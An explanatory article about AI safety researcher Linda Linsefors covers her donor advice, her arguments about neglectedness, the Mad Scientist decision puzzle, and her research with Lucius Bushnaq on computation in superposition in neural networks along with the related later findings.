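In January 2024 Linsefors published a list, for individual donors, of the AI safety projects she guessed were most cost-effective. She argued that people in AI safety had grown used to having plenty of money and had stopped asking what it bought. She also warned donors not to assume that Open Philanthropy was already funding everything worthwhile. Hepburn's experience with the donor who waited for the Long-Term Future Fund shows the harm that kind of assumption can do.

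She put online infrastructure first, meaning projects in which a small team can serve a very large number of people. Her leading example was Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group that maintains many of the field's websites. One of these, aisafety.training, lists courses and events, and she considered it the most useful single link to give a newcomer. The group's main problem was that too few people knew about its sites, and its second was a lack of money. Paid staff would make the sites more reliable, and a calendar is much more useful if people can trust it to be complete. She also listed AI Safety Camp; BlueDot Impact, which runs large online courses; and Apart, which runs weekend research sprints.

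Low-cost hubs came second. These are places outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area where researchers can work together without paying those cities' rents. She expected them to achieve less per dollar than the online projects but thought they could absorb more money.

Linsefors described all of this as guesswork, not based on calculations, and disclosed that she was one of the camp's organisers. Her argument gives good reason to expect a low cost per user, since another visitor to a website costs almost nothing, but it is much weaker evidence of how much each visitor benefits. A hub that gives twenty people two years of full-time research could easily be worth more than a calendar that thousands of people glance at, so her ranking needs to be supported by the numbers she invited others to supply.

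She also expected gaps to remain once governments began spending on AI safety. She expected governments to fund evaluations of AI models, interpretability (research on how models work internally) and prestigious academics. She didn't expect them to support training and community-building outside academia, more obscure research directions, or people without standard credentials.

One partial test of her predictions is the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with backing from several partners. Its priorities include interpretability and evaluation, as she predicted. They also include theoretical work in areas such as computational complexity and game theory, so the UK government was more adventurous about research topics than she expected. But the fund is for research and doesn't fill the gap she foresaw in training newcomers.

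### Judging solutions, not problems, by how neglected they are

Effective altruists often compare problems by their importance, their tractability (how easy it is to make progress on them) and their neglectedness. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by how many people or dollars already go to a problem. Linsefors and Ace (2023) argued in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* that it would be better to count the people and dollars going to a particular solution. Amber Dawn Ace wrote the post from an old draft by Linsefors.

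A problem can receive a lot of money while its best solutions get almost none. For example, hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that amount goes to work on how to feed people afterwards, such as research into food that grows without sunlight. In a comment, Linsefors applied the same idea to politics, which she expected to contain many neglected interventions even though the field as a whole is far from neglected.

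The two authors admitted that solutions are harder to list than problems, especially solutions nobody has thought of yet. They also noted that every solution brings smaller problems. For instance, mass vaccination is a solution to disease, but someone still has to work out how to distribute the vaccines.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the impact of someone's work depends on the problem, the solution and how well the person fits the job, multiplied together. He agreed that effective altruists might pay too little attention to solutions, and that a great solution to a second-tier problem can beat an average solution to a top one. But he thought problems differ more in effectiveness than solutions do. He also said the best solutions change too quickly to plan a career around, whereas someone can spend ten or twenty years preparing to work on a problem.

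Carl Shulman, a researcher, supported a similar view with numbers. Another commenter, Arepo, had argued that malaria nets are neglected but global health as a whole isn't. Shulman answered that helping the world's poor is itself neglected. He cited estimates that giving poor people cash does roughly 100 times as much direct good as spending the money in a rich country, and that malaria nets do 1,000 times as much or more. Choosing whom to help therefore accounts for a factor of about 100, and choosing nets over cash adds only another factor of ten or so. Arepo countered that it is hard to call helping the poor neglected when official development aid comes to nearly $200 billion a year.

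A factor of ten is still well worth having, so Shulman's figures don't make Linsefors's advice wrong, but they suggest using it after choosing a problem. Two other replies are stronger objections to her advice, because they concern whether anyone can reliably measure how neglected a solution is.

A commenter called DirectedEvolution, who works in biotechnology, pointed out that if a problem gets plenty of attention and one solution gets none, other people may have looked at that solution and rejected it. Whether something seems neglected also depends on how broadly you define its category. DirectedEvolution was applying to a company that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to particular targets. The company has almost no competitors if you count only aptamer sensors, but a huge number if you count every kind of laboratory test.

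The other reply, from a commenter called jackva, corrected a factual claim. Linsefors and Ace had written that only a few organisations worked on preserving rainforests, which they considered one of the best responses to climate change. Jackva answered that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions like this. He said the mistake mattered little to the overall argument, but it shows how easily someone can misjudge a solution's funding in a field they don't know well. Linsefors said in the same discussion that she mostly thinks about AI risk.

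### Underestimating one's own power, and getting on with professionals

In forum comments from 2026, Linsefors argued that well-meaning people often do harm because they underestimate their own power. Her main example is the safety researcher who publishes a way to make AI more capable, thinking it doesn't matter because the idea is obvious or someone else would publish it anyway. She recalled that about a decade earlier, effective altruists advised aspiring safety researchers to do a PhD in ordinary machine learning, reasoning that so many people already worked on capabilities that one more would make no difference. She suspects that AI companies that believe they have to race may be making the same mistake. She got the idea from a talk by the researcher Richard Ngo on how people in AI safety had ended up helping capabilities, and she thinks that underestimating one's own power explains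 some of those cases but not all.

She advises people to give extra weight to the possibility that they are powerful, since that is when their choices matter. Someone who underestimates their power can publish a dangerous method without anyone else misjudging them. Someone who overestimates it may take on an important job and fail, but this hurts others only if they also believed in that person. She doesn't claim that underestimating yourself is the more common mistake.

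The contrast is less sharp than she makes it. Someone who starts an AI company believing they can steer the whole industry towards safety may do a lot of harm by overestimating their influence, even if they succeed at the job.

Linsefors also joined a discussion about an office where policy professionals weren't mixing well with rationalists, a community that grew up around the forum LessWrong and takes a strong interest in AI risk. Some commenters wanted the rationalists to hide their oddities. She thought many rationalists could do that for a day but not every day. She recalled that when London's AI safety office rented desks from the co-working company WeWork, WeWork constantly complained that the researchers went without shoes and napped on the shared sofas.

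She guessed that much of the divide is between people who lean towards autism and people who don't, so neither side can simply learn the other's manners. She described her thoughts on this as low-confidence speculation, and they rest on little more than her own experience. She suggested giving each group its own floor or room, asking visitors to follow local customs, and encouraging everyone to mix on Fridays. But she expected any plan to backfire if the rationalists made it alone. She thought they should first make friends with a few of the professionals, one at a time, and then work out a plan with them.

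## Her research, from decision puzzles to computation in superposition

Linsefors's early research posts mostly belong to agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what it means for a system to have goals, beliefs and choices. One example is *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a puzzle she posted without an answer. Alice, a computer scientist, has solved both general AI and alignment. She has two files on her computer that would each start a superintelligent AI. One AI shares human values, and the other wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. They are otherwise identical, including in how they make decisions. Alice flips a coin, gets heads and starts the friendly AI. Some years later, it learns about the coin flip. Linsefors asked whether it should now cooperate with the paperclip maximiser that Alice never started.

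To cooperate, the friendly AI would have to spend some of its resources on paperclips. This would improve nothing in its own world, so an AI that considers only the effects of its actions should refuse. But the paperclip maximiser makes decisions in the same way, so if the friendly AI refuses after heads, the paperclip maximiser would have refused after tails, and humanity would have got nothing. An AI that chooses its policy as if the coin had not yet landed therefore has a reason to cooperate. One respondent expected causal and evidential decision theory, which evaluate individual actions, to reject cooperation. Updateless and functional decision theory, which evaluate the whole decision procedure, might accept it.

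A commenter called cousin_it proposed a deal in which whichever AI Alice started would turn 60% of the universe into paperclips and leave 40% to humanity. Without a deal, each side has a 50% chance of getting everything. The deal raises the paperclip maximiser's average share from 50% to 60% and lowers humanity's from 50% to 40%, but cousin_it thought people would gladly accept this to avoid an even chance of losing everything.

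The two AIs never meet, so they also need a way to trust each other. Cousin_it proposed that each AI keep its side of the deal only if it can prove, in under a million steps, that the friendly AI keeps its side if and only if the paperclip maximiser does. If both AIs run this test, either both keep the deal or neither does, so the statement is true. Cousin_it used a version of Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, to argue that both would find the proof. If one AI tried to cheat, there would be no proof and the other would give up nothing. Each AI has to know the other's source code, which is plausible here if the friendly AI can still read Alice's second file.

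One commenter objected that risk aversion is a flaw that humanity should get rid of if it could. A risk-neutral humanity would turn the deal down. Cousin_it answered that people meet their most important needs first. If bread and a circus ticket each cost a dollar, someone who needs the bread more sensibly prefers a certain dollar to a 60% chance of two. For the same reason, the first part of the universe is worth more to humanity than the rest.

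Another commenter thought that a paperclip maximiser would never reward anyone for cooperating in a world that didn't happen. Someone pointed out in reply that wanting paperclips is a matter of values, and that such an AI could still use a decision theory that favours cooperation. The commenter accepted the correction.

A harder objection was that the answer depends on what the friendly AI cares about. If it cares only about its own universe, it has no reason to waste half of it on paperclips. The proof mechanism shows how the two AIs could keep a deal, but not why the friendly AI should still want one after learning that the coin landed heads. Cousin_it also assumed that both AIs would somehow settle on the same split.

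Linsefors also posted a suggested solution to naturalized induction. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) describes this as the problem of building a system that makes accurate predictions while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as part of the physical world. In *Call for cognitive science in AI safety*, Linsefors argued that cognitive scientists and AI safety researchers should follow their own curiosity but collaborate, so that each group can ground its work in the other's knowledge. Three people cosigned the post. A moderator moved it off the forum's front page because it was a call to action.

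Some of her other posts were about probability, including the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin flip decides whether someone wakes up once or twice, with no memory of an earlier waking. In a comment, Linsefors argued that a prior belief is wrong only if it gives the true outcome a probability of zero. She thought much of the confusion about such puzzles comes from trying to solve problems that don't contain enough information to have a single answer.

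### Fitting many small circuits into one network

Her later research is more mathematical and easier to test. In June 2025, during her break from organising the camp, Linsefors and the camp alumnus Lucius Bushnaq published a method for running many small neural networks inside a larger one. Their work contributes to interpretability, where one of the main obstacles is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Computation in superposition, which means computing more functions than the network has neurons, is harder than storing features this way.

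*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that this is possible for simple logic. In its construction, each neuron detects whether at least two features from a random subset are active. The network then computes whether a particular pair is active by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

Also in 2024, Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended this approach from logic gates to small networks of any kind, which they called circuits. But they had miscalculated how errors pass from one layer to the next, and the errors grew too large over several layers. Linsefors described the same problem in a forum comment about an earlier design. Her calculation agreed with the original for one layer, but the noise grew too much from layer to layer. Bushnaq suggested a different design that seemed to work.

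The corrected construction has T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and one large network with D neurons per layer. The large network has too few neurons for every circuit to have its own, but at most z circuits are active on any one input.

1. Divide each layer of the large network into d blocks of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Neurons from the same circuit therefore never overlap.
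2. Copy each circuit neuron onto S neurons in its block, spaced so that any two circuits share at most one of them. The spacing comes from a method based on prime factors.
3. To get from one layer to the next, average each circuit's copies to recover its values, apply that circuit's weights, and write the results onto its neurons in the next layer. The large network's weights are the sum of these operations for all T circuits.
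4. Shuffle the circuits' positions at every layer, so that they don't keep sharing neurons with the same neighbours.

The copies limit the error when circuits overlap. If each circuit neuron had only one copy, a single overlapping active circuit could overwhelm its value. With S copies, each overlapping circuit can disturb only one of them, and averaging the copies divides the error by S. Even if a circuit overlaps with every active circuit, their combined error is only about z/S.

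The largest error takes two layers to develop. In the first layer, the active circuits' signals spill over into inactive circuits that share their neurons, with a typical error of √(zd/D). In the second layer, the inactive circuits' weights, which are still part of the network, process the spillover and pass some of it back to the active circuits as noise. Every inactive circuit that received spillover adds to this noise, and the number of these circuits grows with T, so the error on an active circuit becomes about √(zTd²/D²). This error then keeps growing with each layer.

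This problem doesn't arise in a network with only one computing layer, because the inputs can be arranged exactly as that layer requires. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore warned that experiments on such networks could miss the main difficulty.

To control the noise, they used the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input. Neurons used only by inactive circuits stay off as long as the noise is small. Without any suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) at every layer, which is always more than one when the circuits outnumber the available neurons.

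For every circuit to work on every input, T can be at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithms. The limit falls with z² because more active circuits create more noise and because more combinations of circuits could go wrong. When few circuits are active, the limit is close to the number of weights in a layer of the large network divided by the number in a layer of a small circuit, which makes sense because a network can't hold more information than its weights do.

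By contrast, the number of features that a network can merely store grows exponentially with its width. Doubling the width roughly squares the number of features it can store but allows only about four times as many circuits. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) had also proved lower bounds on the number of neurons a network needs to compute in superposition.

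Linsefors expects that any network computing in superposition over several layers will use only a small fraction of its neurons for each circuit, because a connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. In her early experiments, networks with one computing layer didn't show this pattern unless she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper layer. She regarded this as weak evidence, partly because she had trained the networks to minimise squared error, which probably doesn't encourage superposition.

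### Testing the construction

In December 2025 Linsefors and Bushnaq published a test in which they set the weights by hand. The interpretability company Goodfire and the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported the work.

Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer, but only if an on/off signal is on. The signal is there because the construction requires inactive circuits to turn small errors into zero, and plain rotations would pass those errors along. Each circuit uses two neurons per layer for the vector and two more to push the signal back to exactly on or off. There are six layers including the input, so each circuit performs five rotations. The construction was designed for circuits with unrelated weights, but these circuits had a lot in common, so the two researchers changed it to embed the shared part of the weights separately.

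Their main example had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits, the most their placement method could fit with six copies of each circuit neuron. With one circuit active at a time, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four rotations, but all 557 circuits did so for only the first two. With two circuits active, they all did so for only the first rotation, and with three active, at least one circuit failed on the first.

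The theory predicts small errors well but badly underestimates larger ones. With one active circuit, the formula predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error was at least 1. The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. When noise does switch one on, that neuron lets through more noise, which switches on more neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this a "seizure", a name they got from a commenter.

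A network this size gains almost nothing from their method. If each circuit had its own four neurons, the network could fit 1,000/4 = 250 circuits without noise. The theoretical limit for very wide networks, D²/d², would be 62,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. The researchers found it hard to fit even 500 circuits, which is twice the number that fit without noise but less than 1% of the theoretical limit.

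In a comment, Linsefors said that the method works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that limit is also 250 circuits, as many as it could hold if each circuit had its own neurons. She acknowledged that the networks she could run on her laptop didn't leave room for much superposition. If the same threshold held for a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, it could hold 25,000 of these circuits, compared with 2,500 if each had its own neurons, but the experiment is too small to establish that.

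### How language models might memorise so much

If independent circuits use this much of a network's capacity, it is surprising that language models can memorise so many facts. Linsefors and Bushnaq offered two explanations, which they described as speculative. Circuits for memorised facts may need only a few layers, so errors have less time to build up. The facts also may not need independent circuits. For example, a model could use the same neurons to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is", since both answers are Paris.

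A toy model in *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* has to recognise whether a first name and a last name belong to the same famous person. Some neurons in the trained network give each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score: Babe gets +1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton gets +2 and Manning −2. Babe Ruth's scores add up to 0, which marks a famous pair, while Peyton Ruth's add up to 1. Two neurons can check many pairs this way, so the network doesn't need a separate circuit for each one.

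Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore suspected that a model like GPT-2 may not have many more independent circuits than neurons. Bushnaq's early attempts to break such models into components suggested the same, and he doubted that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit. This would be good news for interpretability, because researchers would have fewer circuits to understand.

### Which later results apply to deep networks

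Gibson, a researcher who commented on the December post, asked whether the circuits could spend more neurons on their on/off signals. Linsefors replied that for this task the network could copy the signals forward from the start. She hadn't done that because she wanted a general method, and she expected that in real networks, earlier computations determine which circuits later layers use.

In *block structured computation in superposition*, Gibson (2025) then found a construction with no error when exactly one circuit is active. It divides the neurons into D/d blocks and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks. The computation alternates between these two blocks from layer to layer, while a large negative input keeps every other block at zero. There are (D/d)² possible pairs, so 62,500 circuits with four neurons per layer would fit into a network 1,258 neurons wide, with two extra layers. Gibson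 tested an earlier version with 16,384 circuits.

Gibson's result applies to networks of any depth, but it avoids the noise problem because only one circuit is active and no others can interfere with it. Gibson says the result doesn't directly extend to several active circuits. The input also has to specify which circuit to use. A commenter pointed out that this could let a network avoid storing information that a real network would have to store, and Gibson agreed that this was a good argument against the set-up.

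Most of the other recent results concern a single layer, where the error that limits Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction can't arise. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) examined a trained network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its apparent advantage came from an unintended mixing of inputs into the answers it was trained to give. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

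*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, July 2026) reports that a layer of 50 neurons learned to compute all 100 functions about equally well when trained to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squared error, the network learned half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. The fourth power penalises large errors much more, so ignoring a function adds too much to the loss. This supports Linsefors's suspicion that squared error was the wrong choice for her own experiments.

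The trained network uses five to seven neurons for each function, and each neuron serves ten to twelve functions. This looks a lot like the copying in Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, where each neuron in the main example serves about 13 circuits. But the network learned this pattern without any noise from earlier layers, so the result doesn't confirm her explanation that such noise forces circuits to use few neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition still arises in deeper networks.

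Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found similar codes in another trained one-layer network. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated how many dimensions a stored set of features needs for a single layer to read logical functions from it reliably. Their results are much more precise than the limits for deep networks, but don't cover noise that builds up over several layers.
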